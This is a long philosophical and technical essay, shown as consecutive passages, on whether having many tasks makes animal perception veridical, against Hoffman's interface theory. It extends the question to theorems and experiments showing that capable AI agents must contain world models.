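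The interface theory's comparison of perception to a computer desktop helps show why the argument doesn't support the last claim either. Someone who only opens files needs an icon for each file. If she also has to free up space, the desktop must show how large the files are, and if she has to rescue damaged data, it must show where the pieces lie on the disk. Each new task requires the desktop to show more of the machine's structure. But she never needs to know whether the bits are magnetised patches or trapped electrons, because both work equally well for her. Similarly, many tasks can make an animal's percepts match a pattern of relations in the world without revealing what stands in those relations.

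### Merging states without misrepresenting them

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen holds that a percept is veridical if its content, meaning what it conveys about the world, is true. He defended this view against Hoffman in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, a 2019 exchange on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. One of his examples is metamers, lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same colour. Vision doesn't distinguish them, but it doesn't follow that vision misrepresents them, just as a thermometer marked only in tens of degrees isn't wrong because it is coarse.

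On this view, we can't tell whether an interface is veridical until we know what its percepts mean. The frog's blue percept is true of pools with salinities of 45 and 55 if it means "good for eggs", but false of both if it means "salinity of exactly 50". Cohen points out that Hoffman's games don't determine which meaning is right, so the winning strategies may have represented payoffs accurately.

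Hoffman answers that payoffs are not features of a world without organisms, since they cease to exist if the organism does. Cohen replies that his having a hand also depends on an organism, yet he can perceive that he has one. That seems right, because a relation between a frog and a pool can be as real as the frog and the pool are. Hoffman's point still has some force against a stronger realism, because a frog that perceived only a pool's value to frogs would know very little about the pool.

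This limit is less severe when a percept guides many tasks. A percept that guides egg-laying, feeding and escape can't just mean "good", because the pool at salinity 5 is good for food and bad for eggs. We could still interpret the percept as a list of payoffs, one for each task, but "salinity near 5" is shorter and explains why those payoffs go together. As the number of tasks grows, the list becomes a more roundabout way to describe salinity.

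### People and dung beetles

Berke and colleagues draw the boldest realist conclusion. They argue that because people have so many goals, human perception is probably highly veridical, and that we "perceive the world as it is, after all". They suggest that a dung beetle may have only one goal for its ball of dung, so the interface theory might be right about beetles and other animals with a limited range of behaviour.

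The conclusion about people goes well beyond the simulations. It uses the interface theory's definition of veridical perception, which requires percepts to preserve *all* the structures of some part of the world, leaving aside such things as X-rays and quarks. The simulations tested only one structure, order along a single dimension, with two percepts. The conclusion also requires human goals to vary in the right way and human perception to stay fixed when those goals change, and the simulations assumed both.

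The contrast with the beetle is also too simple. Ball-rolling beetles use dung to feed themselves and raise their young, and they steer by the sun, the moon or the Milky Way as they roll a ball away. They can also steer by the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which people can barely see. So even if a beetle has few uses for dung, it can distinguish patterns of polarised light that look the same to us.

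Two animals often can't be ranked by how veridically they perceive. In the four-pool example, the egg-laying and feeding interfaces each separate two pairs of pools that the other merges, so neither is finer. Only an encoding that separates all four pools is finer than both. People may well perceive more than beetles on most dimensions, but that has to be shown for each dimension, and counting goals can't show it.

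### Accuracy relative to a way of life

In the preprint, Dalla Riva avoids ranking species and instead describes each species' perception as accurate relative to its own tasks. Dalla Riva links this idea to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's concept of the *Umwelt*, the world as a particular species perceives it. Uexküll's best-known example was the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin and then lets go. The tick does not distinguish a deer from a dog. In Dalla Riva's terms, this is not an error, because the tick has never had a task that depended on the difference. A bat and a primate in the same forest canopy also have different tasks and merge different states, and neither has privileged access to reality.

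This standard is relative to a species but not subjective, because whether frogs' eggs survive equally well at salinities of 30 and 70 is a fact about frogs and water. If they don't, a frog that can't tell the two salinities apart loses eggs.

Dalla Riva presents the result as a settlement in which Hoffman is right about differences that no task depends on, because selection leaves perception free to ignore them, and Berke and colleagues are right about all the others. But part of this agreement comes from the definition of ecological veridicality. Suppose all mammals' blood is equally good for a tick and finding blood is its only task. A tick with two percepts, "mammal" and "no mammal", would then be as ecologically veridical as any animal could be. Someone who thinks perception hides nearly everything about the world could accept that without changing their view.

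The two sides disagree about how the number of distinctions an animal must perceive grows with the number of its tasks. Hoffman and Singh doubted that more tasks would make perception more informative about the world. On Dalla Riva's account they usually do, so an animal with a varied enough life must register a great many differences. The account therefore leaves less room for a thoroughgoing interface in animals like us than in ticks.

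Selection may also stop short of this standard. Singh and Prakash point out that an animal's perception needs to be only slightly better tuned than its competitors', not perfectly tuned. But a competitor with slightly better perception can always appear later, so the minimum may keep rising.

### Perception compared with other measurements

Barton Anderson, who also made the argument about salt regulation, proposed a form of realism based on comparing perception with other procedures of measurement. He thought it pointless to define veridicality by comparing a percept with the world apart from all observation, because we can never make that comparison. In a passage that Dalla Riva quotes, Anderson calls veridicality "a measure of the congruence between different sets of observables". For example, if pools that taste equally salty to us give the same reading on a conductivity meter, and pools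 that taste different give different readings, then taste is veridical relative to the meter.

Experiments can test this claim, and the vision scientist Zygmunt Pizlo thinks that our perception of three-dimensional shape has already passed. The image of an object on the retina is flat, and many different solids could have produced it. In *Philosophizing cannot substitute for experimentation*, Pizlo (2015) argues that symmetry solves this problem, because if the visual system assumes that objects are symmetrical, it always recovers their shapes correctly. "Correctly" here has to mean that the shape we see agrees with the shape we would measure by other means.

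The difficulty with Anderson's proposal is choosing the other measurement. The frog's egg-laying interface disagrees with a salinity meter, because the interface treats salinities of 30 and 70 as the same. But it agrees with an easily built meter that shows how far the salinity is from 50. Anderson held that proving perception non-veridical would require showing that *no* set of physical observables matches its categories. Almost any encoding would pass that test, so passing it is little evidence that perception is veridical.

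An animal's tasks can narrow the choice of measurement procedure. A meter that shows how far the salinity is from 50 would help a frog looking for somewhere to lay its eggs but would be useless to a hungry one, whereas an ordinary salinity meter would help both. This gives us a reason to judge a frog with many goals by the ordinary meter. Dalla Riva goes further and treats the tasks themselves as Anderson's other procedure of measurement. That changes the proposal, because ecological veridicality only requires percepts to be at least as fine as the differences in payoff, while congruence would also count against finer percepts.

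Hoffman, Singh and Prakash objected that agreement between observations shows coherence, not truth. In their view, the measurements of physics extend the human interface, so taste and the meter may agree only as two icons for the same file do. But we can measure salinity by how well water conducts electricity, how high a float sits in it, or how much residue it leaves when boiled away. If these quite different methods all rank the pools alike, the pools very probably differ in some respect that all three pick up. The agreement supports a real difference and a real order, though it doesn't prove that salt is ultimately the kind of thing we take it to be.

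### The wrong vocabulary

Hoffman and his co-authors gave these answers to their critics between 2015 and 2019, before Berke and colleagues published their simulations, so the answers don't address them. But the answers include a claim that the simulations may be unable to challenge, that perception uses the wrong vocabulary altogether. Files have no colour, so a blue icon can't match a file's colour even approximately. Singh and Prakash say the same of space-time, physical objects, shape, position and movement. In their view, natural selection gave our species these terms, and no description of reality that uses them could be true.

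They predict from this that physicists will find that space-time is not fundamental, that no object has a definite position, momentum or spin when nobody observes it, and that neurons cause none of our behaviour or experience. Singh and Prakash say that every relevant experiment so far has agreed with the prediction about objects, including one with entangled electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart.

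The experiments are weaker evidence than this suggests. Under standard assumptions, they rule out theories in which local causes fix every measured value in advance. But David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which allows influences to act instantly at a distance, predicts the same results and gives every particle a definite position at all times. And even if space-time turns out to depend on something more fundamental, it could still be real, just as a thermometer reading can be correct even though temperature comes from the motion of molecules.

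Singh and Prakash also rely on what they call the invention of symmetry theorem. According to this theorem, the structure in our percepts, and our success in predicting how it changes when we act, are evidence only that the world has at least a certain number of states. Suppose that a person turning on the spot sees eight landmarks come round in a cycle. The reality might be a computer that stores a number from 0 to 7, adds one each time the person turns to the next landmark, and goes back to 0 after 7. The person would perceive a ring of landmarks even though nothing in the computer was round. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar difficulty for Bertrand Russell's theory of perception in 1928 by pointing out that any collection with enough members can be given any structure we like.

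Payoffs limit this freedom, because nobody chose them to fit the percepts. If neighbouring landmarks have similar payoffs on most of the person's tasks, the states behind them form a ring in their effects on that person. The eight numbers in the computer would then have a real circular relation to each other, though not a spatial one. Having many tasks can support little more of the fourth claim than this.

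Singh and Prakash ask why three-dimensional objects, with shapes and positions, are a good compromise if perception is a compromise between many payoff functions. They leave the question open, but a realist can answer that grasping, climbing, hiding and throwing all depend on how matter is arranged in three dimensions. A non-spatial world might produce the same payoffs, so this answer isn't a proof. But defenders of the interface theory would then have to explain why the payoffs of so many unrelated actions fit a spatial pattern.

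Hoffman argues from evolution that the vocabulary of our perceptions is the wrong one for describing the world. His argument rests on the claim that selection almost surely leads to perceptions that preserve none of the world's structure. If varied tasks select for perceptions that preserve some of it, the evolutionary argument no longer supports his conclusion. The vocabulary could still be wrong, but the argument for that would have to come from physics or philosophy.

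### Models that assume an ordered world

Berke and colleagues acknowledge that both their simulations and those of the interface theory depend on ordered resources. A simulation that starts with eleven ordered resources can't show that anything in the real world is ordered. Pendaran Roberts made this complaint about Hoffman's models in a comment on Leiter Reports: "You get out what you put in." He imagined giving the can-gathering robots a winter to prepare for, so they had a reason to tell ten cans from none, and he expected perception to follow the world's structure more closely as needs multiplied. This was an informal version of the argument from many tasks, three years before the simulations. But Roberts also asked what we should put into a model to make it realistic, and he doubted that anyone could answer without assuming what reality is like.

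Hoffman's games also assume an order among the resources, because without one an interface would have nothing to disregard. But he can grant realists their ordered world for the sake of argument, without believing in it himself, and then show that selection would not preserve its order. He also told Cohen that his general framework assumes only that events in the world can have probabilities, and that its results therefore apply whatever other structures the world has.

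Berke and colleagues can reply in the same way, by granting the same ordered world and showing that selection *would* preserve its order if tasks were varied enough. This blocks Hoffman's inference whether or not the world really is ordered. But their further conclusion that people perceive the world as it is depends heavily on whether the world really is ordered, so the objection damages that conclusion more than it damages their rebuttal.

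Hoffman faces a similar problem when he makes positive claims about reality. Hummel, writing for the Psychonomic Society, said that the thesis leads to solipsism and contradicts itself. Singh and Prakash answered that they posit a world distinct from perception and that their theory makes predictions that could fail. Jeremy Stafford-Deitsch, another commenter on the blog, put the problem more precisely by asking how Hoffman could use evolution to show that the objects we perceive are unreal, when evolution is a theory about such objects. Someone else on the blog replied that Hoffman needs only evolutionary game theory, which deals with abstract strategies rather than genes or space-time. But the mathematics applies only where things reproduce and vary, and our evidence that anything does so comes from observing animals, plants and microbes.

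Hoffman can answer this by offering his argument only to show that realism and evolutionary theory conflict. We would then have to give up one of them, but the argument wouldn't show which. The case for many tasks may remove the conflict, because people who trust biology can conclude from it that eyes with many uses should be fairly reliable about whatever those uses depend on. This would not persuade a sceptic, who doubts the biology too. But it is a test that realism could have failed, and failure would have been serious because a science that implied its own observations were worthless would undermine its own evidence.

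### Differences that nobody's survival depended on

An ecologically veridical animal can miss most of what exists, and it could not discover the gaps by examining its percepts. These gaps can be dangerous, as when people fail to smell carbon monoxide at lethal concentrations. Our ancestors presumably met such concentrations too rarely for selection to favor detecting the gas, or met them along with smoke, which they could smell.

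People work around such gaps by making the hidden difference affect something they can perceive. A detector sounds an alarm when carbon monoxide is present, and gas companies add a strong-smelling compound to natural gas so that people notice leaks. People don't need better senses to tell an alarm from silence, which is the kind of ability that ecological veridicality provides. So they can learn about differences they can't perceive directly. A difference that never affected anything perceptible would stay hidden from science too, but that counts only against the view that we perceive everything.

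Chris Fields, who has since written papers with Hoffman, raised the opposite puzzle when he asked Hoffman and his co-authors why we see so much that seems to have nothing to do with fitness, such as every crevice in the bark of a tree or the patterns on clouds from 35,000 feet. Singh and Prakash replied that we see fine detail only in a region one or two degrees wide, though we seem to see it everywhere. They added that sharp central vision benefits predators and animals that live in trees, and that we can't turn it off when we don't need it. This second point comes close to the argument from many tasks, because it attributes the surplus detail to a visual system that stays the same whether or not the current goal requires such detail.

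### Old goals and new ones

Berke and colleagues list more than a dozen things someone might do with a tree branch, such as using it as a weapon, roasting marshmallows, or replacing the leg of a standing desk. The list shows how many goals people can think of, but selection could respond only to goals that our ancestors had over many generations. The number of goals people have today is therefore poor evidence about how evolution shaped their eyes.

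Counting ancestral goals by name would understate how varied their payoffs were. Dalla Riva lists a few goals for a primate: finding fruit, avoiding predators, moving through its terrain, choosing mates and keeping track of other members of its species. Each covers many payoff functions. A branch that is good to stand on may be bad to jump to or impossible to break off, and its thickness, angle and distance matter differently in each case. So even a few broad goals may have required a good deal of perceptual accuracy.

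Distinctions preserved for old goals also help with new ones. Suppose a species has evolved with five threshold tasks on our scale of eleven salinities, with cuts just above 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. It needs six percepts, which group the salinities in neighbouring pairs and leave 11 by itself. If it then faces the other five threshold tasks and learns the best response to each percept, it removes 75 per cent of the squared error on these new tasks. A species that evolved with one symmetrical payoff peaking at 6 also needs six percepts, but they merge 1 with 11, 2 with 10 and so on. On the same new tasks, learning removes only 25 per cent of its error. The first species adapts better because its percepts group neighbouring salinities.

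Perception shaped by old goals can serve new ones only if the new goals depend on the same dimensions of the environment. Driving a car depends on distance, speed and direction, which mattered to primates long before cars existed. But avoiding carbon monoxide depends on detecting a gas we can't learn to smell.

Learning can bring out differences that the senses register but people normally ignore. Professional chick sexers learn to tell male from female day-old chicks, which look alike to most people. The light they needed was already reaching their eyes, and training taught them to use it. Training cannot teach people to tell metameric lights apart, because these lights affect the eye's receptors identically and so give the brain no difference to learn from.

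Dalla Riva notes that animals partly create their own tasks by changing their surroundings, so in principle culture could also change what selection favours. But it has probably had little time to do so. Writing has existed for about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, and for most of that time few people could read. If human perception now reveals far more of the world than survival once required, learning and instruments probably explain more of the difference than any recent change in our senses.

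## Learners trained for one task and for many

The argument from many tasks doesn't require natural selection, since training also adjusts a neural network's encoding until the network performs well. Researchers can train one network on a single task and another on a thousand, then compare them, which they can't do with frogs. They have also proved theorems about how much information about the world an artificial agent must have captured if it succeeds at many tasks.

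### One representation for several tasks

A network built for several tasks often has early layers shared by all the tasks and a separate output for each. Dalla Riva matches the representation that the shared layers compute to the encoding, and the outputs to readouts. The states that an encoding merges correspond to learned invariances, which are changes in the input that don't change the representation.

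Much of the mathematical theory of shared representations concerns learning from less data. According to Dalla Riva's summary, Jonathan Baxter showed in 2000 that training on several related tasks can reduce the number of examples needed. In 2016, Andreas Maurer and colleagues worked out when learning a joint representation is better than learning each task separately.

A learner needs fewer examples per task when many tasks share one encoding, because the bits that specify the encoding are divided among the tasks. With the eleven salinities and two colours from the simulations, an encoding takes 11 bits to specify, one for the colour of each salinity, and a readout that accepts or rejects each colour takes 2 bits. By a standard bound, the number of examples a learner needs before its training score reliably predicts its later score grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits it has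 to learn. If k tasks share one encoding, each task accounts for 2 + 11/k bits, which is 13 bits for a single task, 3.1 for ten and 2.1 for a hundred. With a hundred tasks, each one therefore needs about a sixth as many examples as a task learned alone.

The bound applies equally to all 2,048 encodings, including interfaces and order-preserving encodings. If every task rewards the middle of the range, sharing only helps the learner reach an interface sooner. The bound also applies only to the average over the tasks, so a shared representation can score well overall and still fail at a rare task. We need to know which states the tasks separate to conclude anything about the world, and Dalla Riva's theorem makes that an explicit condition.

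### Models that predict only reward

Some learners also have a model, a set of predictions about where each action leads. If a learner has only one source of reward, its model can leave out everything that doesn't help to predict that reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning call two models value equivalent if they give the same values for the rewards and courses of action under consideration, even if they differ in other ways. A value-equivalent model is like a perceptual interface in that it can guide action while leaving out much of the environment.

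Suppose a hop takes the frog to pool 1 or pool 3 with equal probability. Eggs are worth 0, 10, 10 and 0 in the four pools, so the expected payoff is 5. A model that wrongly predicts an equal chance of pool 1 or pool 2 also gives 5, so a frog deciding whether to hop to lay eggs would lose nothing by using it. But the model gives the wrong payoff for feeding, because food is worth 10 in pools 1 and 2 but not in pool 3.

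Feeding and egg-laying together still don't expose every error. A model that predicts pool 2 or pool 4 gives the same expected payoffs as the truth, 5 for eggs and 5 for food. The two tasks separate every pair of pools but don't determine how likely the frog is to land in each. Determining those probabilities takes a third task, such as one that has a payoff only in pool 1. In general, N states require N − 1 independent payoff functions, because the probabilities must also add up to 1. For the eleven salinities, the ten threshold tasks are enough, since the expected payoff on each is the probability of landing above its threshold. An accurate model of what actions do can therefore require more tasks than ecological veridicality does.

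Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m actions, where we start out knowing nothing about where the actions lead. If we then learn the best action in every state for one reward function, we gain exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. The amount is the same for every reward function that isn't constant.

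With 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy for one reward function conveys about 46 bits about the environment, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The best policies for k reward functions can convey at most k times 46 bits, so conveying even one bit for each probability would take at least 41 reward functions. Writing down one of five actions for each of 20 states also takes about 46 bits, so Harwood and colleagues' result means that no part of the policy is predictable in advance. This follows from their assumption that every environment is equally likely. If food always lay to the right, the best policy would be to go right everywhere, and learning this would reveal much less.

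### A fixed goal in changing environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem in which the goal stays the same and the environment changes. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on a network of variables that cause one another, which the decision does not affect. Someone then alters the environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value or shifting all its values, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to choose well without practice in the new conditions.

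An agent's regret is the difference between its expected payoff and the best expected payoff available. If an agent has zero regret for every alteration of this kind, including random mixtures of them, its choices are enough to work out the whole causal network upstream of the payoff, along with the probabilities in it. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions include environments where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average.

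The extraction method is to find the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a frog must either lay its eggs in a pool it cannot see or wait. Laying is worth 1 in a good pool and −1 in a bad one, and waiting is worth 0. We want to find the probability g of a good pool that the frog's choices imply. We tell it that the pool is untouched with probability p and that otherwise somebody has spoiled it. Laying is then worth 2pg − 1 on average, so the best frog lays only if p is above 1/(2g). If it switches at p = 0.625, g must be 0.8. If we allow the frog a regret of up to 0.1, we can conclude from the same switch only that g is between 0.72 and 0.88.

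Changes to the environment can also make an agent track differences that don't currently affect its payoff. The frog's eggs do best at a salinity of 50 and equally well at 30 and 70. Suppose someone changes every pool at 30 to 50 and leaves the pools at 70 alone. To work out how much its prospects have improved, the frog needs to know how common pools at 30 were, separately from pools at 70. An agent with a single goal can therefore need a detailed model if it has to foresee the effects of enough changes. Foreseeing these effects is a much stronger demand than those in the evolutionary models, where a lineage adapts to a change after it happens.

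Richens and Everitt note that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean that an agent will learn one, and that the agent can't learn one if the training data are compatible with several causal networks. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, extracting the causal model from an agent assumes that researchers can ask it unlimited exact questions, and it is an open problem how badly the extraction degrades when they have only samples of the agent's behaviour.

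### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem closest to the argument from changing goals. The goals vary, but the environment stays the same. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that an action in one state leads to another is fixed. The agent observes the state completely, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomness.

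A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its length n is the largest number of sub-goals in any one sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to length n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves half the time.

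To extract P, the researcher gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose that a hop from the bank lands on a certain lily pad with probability 0.3. The agent has to hop 50 times, and its first move commits it to landing on the pad either at most r times or more than r times. The median number of landings is 15, so the best agent picks "more than r" when r is 14 or less and "at most r" when r is 15 or more. A researcher who sees the agent switch at 15 can estimate P as 15/50.

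A less competent agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, it still has to switch at exactly 15. At 50 per cent it can switch at 14, 15 or 16, and at 90 per cent anywhere from 11 to 19. So the switching point gives a fair estimate of P, between 0.22 and 0.38, even when the agent fails at most of what it could achieve.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

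√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each hop takes two sub-goals, one for the attempt and one for its result, so 50 hops plus the opening move make a goal of length 101. The table gives the largest possible error for a common transition and a rare one.

| Goal length | Failure rate | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.07 | 0.015 |
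| 101 | 90% | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.014 |

The bound is loose. For the lily pad and a failure rate of 50 per cent, it allows an error of 0.09, when the true limit is 0.02. But it shows that competence over long goals matters more than near-perfect success over short ones. It also shows that agents can neglect rare events: with goals of length 101 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, an agent could treat a transition that happens once in a hundred attempts as if it never happened.

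An agent that looks only one step ahead is exempt. Each of its goals is to be in one of certain states after the next action, so it only has to know which action makes this most likely. If hopping reaches the pad more often than crawling does, it should hop, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. If the two actions have identical effects, either choice is best, and we can learn nothing about P from the choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to put any useful bound on the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

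The exemption covers only probabilities. The frog choosing among four visible pools also looks just one step ahead, and it still has to tell all four apart. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state, so its input already distinguishes every state. The evolutionary models concern which states a perceiver can merge without losing fitness, while the theorem concerns what a perceiver that merges none must have learned about how states follow one another.

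A model of that kind can contain structure that percepts lack. For example, an agent might hop between five pools in a row, moving only between neighbours, and label the pools in random order. The transition probabilities would still reveal the row, because each pool leads only to its neighbours. An agent with goals that take several steps can therefore gain information about order even if its percepts contain none.

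Richens and colleagues also compare their result with the earlier theorem and conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a pool's temperature affects its salinity within the same time step. An agent with many goals has to predict both values at the next step, but it needs to know which causes the other only if it must also predict what happens when someone heats the pool.

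### How much the theorems assume

The either-or goals elicit the probability from the agent almost directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The point is especially clear in the proof for partly hidden environments, where the best agent makes one informed decision, its opening move, and then wanders at random until it has made all the attempts. The agent only has to judge well which of two outcomes is more likely, and needs no skill at getting around, so it's not surprising that its judgments reveal the probability.

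Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be simpler. Instead of counting landings, we can ask the frog to choose between landing on the pad several times in a row and missing it several times in a row. With P at 0.3, two landings in a row (9 per cent) are more likely than ten misses in a row (2.8 per cent), but three landings (2.7 per cent) are slightly less likely. If the agent gets both comparisons right, we can infer that P lies between about 0.25 and 0.30. This makes the premise more modest, but the agent must still make such comparisons for every transition. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 transitions.

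Two of Cifuentes's remarks limit the result further. First, if reaching a goal quickly mattered, wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy, and the theorem might fail. Second, the goals refer to states of the world, including states the agent can't observe. If they referred only to the agent's observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind them. In the extreme case, every state would look the same to the agent, so no goal could depend on the differences between states. The interface theory describes this situation, and the theorem doesn't settle it.

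The researcher chooses the states that the goals name, so the extracted model is expressed in the researcher's vocabulary. The models recovered by the causal theorem contain hidden variables, and *Math for AI safety* asks whether the variables of one model can always be translated into those of another that makes identical predictions. Without an answer, the theorems can't settle whether perception uses the wrong vocabulary.

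Another difficulty is that a common kind of agent, one whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state, cannot meet the premise for every goal length unless it is optimal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any failure rate below 100 per cent, a suboptimal agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some goal, perhaps a very long one. Small errors can compound, so that an agent that does 1 per cent worse than the best at each step has less than half the best possible success after 69 steps.

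The theorem of Richens and colleagues holds for any fixed goal length, so this doesn't refute it. But they also conclude that, at any failure rate, a model becomes as accurate as we like if the goals are long enough. No imperfect agent of the kind Lu and colleagues describe could supply the evidence for that.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent one transition at a time, with goals that depend on that transition alone. Their bound on the error is

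1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With P at 0.5, a goal length of 50 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, this comes to 0.04, compared with 0.11 under the original bound. The second term doesn't shrink as goals get longer, so the original bound is tighter beyond a length of about 530. Their algorithm also takes the transition probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it is more useful for testing an agent in an environment the tester already understands than for learning about an unfamiliar one.

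An agent that passes for some transitions and fails for others has a model with gaps, and it may be completely wrong about parts of the world that its successful plans never rely on. Lu and colleagues give the example of web tasks, where success often depends on a single step such as logging in. Their agents resemble the ecologically veridical frog, which can treat pools as the same if no task requires it to tell them apart.

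### What an agent has to remember

Real agents often can't see the state they are in, so they must rely on memory. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies which histories an agent's memory may treat as the same. In each test, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Nayebi requires only that the agent bet well on average over a distribution of tests, and allows it to randomize its choices.

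Suppose the event has an 80 per cent chance after one history and a 20 per cent chance after another, but the agent's latest observation is the same in both. If its memory merges the two histories, it will make the same bet, or the same random mixture of bets, after both. The best bet for one history succeeds only 20 per cent of the time after the other, where 80 per cent was possible, a loss of three quarters. If the two histories are equally common, the average loss on this test is 37.5 per cent. An agent whose average loss over all its tests is very small therefore can't have merged many such pairs. This result is the counterpart for memory of the rule that an encoding must keep apart the states its tasks separate.

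As with payoffs, the kind of test determines how much detail an agent needs. A simple bet on whether an event will happen reveals only whether its probability is above one half, so 60 and 90 per cent call for the same bet. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting of this kind doesn't generally reveal the probabilities. If the agent has to choose between a bet on the event and each of several lotteries with different chances of winning, its choices reveal them approximately. With K evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, the average squared error is at most 1/(4K²), so the typical error with ten lotteries is at most 0.05. The lotteries play the same role here as the threshold tasks do for salinity.

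*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops a different assumption, that the agent is told which environment or goal it faces. The theorems on causal models and on goals make this assumption, and researchers extract the agent's model by varying what it is told. An agent that isn't told this has to work out its situation from experience, so whatever it learns about the world must be in its memory.

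Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither makes distinctions that the tests don't require, their memories divide up the possible histories in exactly the same way, though the labels may differ. Nayebi relates this to the hypothesis that networks trained for general purposes converge on one statistical model of reality. The theorem gives that hypothesis only limited support, because two agents with the same single test would converge just as surely, but on an interface. Agreement between networks is evidence about the world only if their tasks were varied enough.

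### Trained networks

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle longer goals. For each agent, the researchers compared the error in the extracted model with the greatest goal length at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4 per cent. They ran the experiment ten times, retraining the agents each time. The average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal length, so agents that could handle goals four times as long had models with about half the error.

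The theorem guarantees nothing about agents that fail completely at some goals, and every agent tested did so at every goal length. The method still recovered the transitions with a low average error, which is more encouraging than the theorem alone. But the world was small, and the agents observed all of it. The experiment also varied how long the agents had trained, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having more goals.

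*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a test with a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The networks estimated the long-run reward of each action for each of several targets. These estimates contain more information than the choice of an action does. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so if we know the values and the rewards, each target gives an equation about the next state. Four targets were enough to recover an accurate model. The arm's state consists of two angles and two speeds, which may be why so few sufficed.

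The targets specified only the position of the fingertip, but researchers could use the extracted model to train near-optimal policies for reaching a particular pair of joint angles or a particular velocity. The model therefore distinguished states that training on position might have merged, such as different joint angles that put the fingertip in the same place. This is probably because the learner was trained to predict future rewards, which depend on more than its present position. If two arms have their fingertips in the same spot, but one is moving towards the next target and the other away from it, they will reach that target at different times. The two states therefore have different values even though their immediate rewards are equal.

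Networks that earned more reward also had more accurate models, and those models worked better for new goals. Reward, accuracy and usefulness for new goals all improved with network size. This fits the claim that success requires a model, but greater size may have improved reward and accuracy for separate reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that one produced the other.

Training on a single objective can also produce a detailed representation. Richens and Everitt describe work from 2022 in which Li and colleagues trained a language-model network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. However, for telling board positions apart, this objective is more like several dozen tasks than one, because a prediction of the legal moves includes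 a yes or no for every empty square.

AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts the structure of folded proteins accurately but, according to a study cited by Richens and Everitt, did not improve understanding of the underlying biochemistry. A system whose task is to predict a protein's final shape does not need to distinguish between two ways of folding that produce the same shape. It can therefore predict accurately without a model of the folding process, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a network has one.

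Researchers who study a network's internal activity often train a second, small network, called a probe, to read some feature of the world from that activity. Richens and colleagues warn that it can then be unclear whether the model of the world is in the agent, the probe, or the combination of the two. Extracting a model from the agent's choices avoids this problem, but it can underestimate what the agent has learned, for example if the agent has a good model but plans badly with it.

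### Training compared with natural selection

In the foraging games of Mark and colleagues, the agent that saw everything lost once each bit of information reduced its payoff enough. Training usually imposes no such penalty on a large network. Extra units use more computing power, but this lowers the training score only if the designers make it do so. A network trained on one task may therefore keep many distinctions it has no use for, because nothing in training removed them. So a distinction found in a network is weaker evidence that its tasks required it than the same distinction found in an animal.

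Rarely useful distinctions also fare differently under selection and gradient training. Under selection, mutation erodes a distinction whose benefit is too small. Gradient training has no such steady random damage, because each step changes the network's settings in the direction that reduces its errors. A very simple learner might have one adjustable number, b, which estimates the difference in value between two pools. The true difference is 1, and it matters in a share q of the training cases. With small, plain gradient steps, b approaches 1 in a time inversely proportional to q. A difference that matters in one case in a hundred therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn as one that always matters, but the learner does learn it if training lasts long enough.

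Many designers add a penalty for large settings, which changes this. If the penalty is λb², the best value of b is q/(q + λ). With λ at 0.1, a difference that always matters ends up at 0.91, close to its true size, while one that matters in a hundredth of cases ends up at 0.09. The penalty acts somewhat like mutation, weakening the distinctions that contribute least. Real networks are far more complicated, and interactions among their settings may preserve a distinction that rarely matters or remove it altogether.

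The assumption of a fixed encoding carries over least securely. In the theorems on goals, the agent receives its goal along with the state, so a network can process the same state differently for every goal from the first layer onwards. The theorems therefore show that the information must be somewhere in the system, but not that any shared representation holds it. For example, the choices of the frog that swaps between an egg-laying and a feeding interface would, across both goals, reveal the difference between all four pools, although the frog never has a percept that distinguishes them all at once. Similarly, 2,000 separate networks with a switch to select the right one would count as a single agent, and its policy could contain an accurate model of the world that none of the networks contained.

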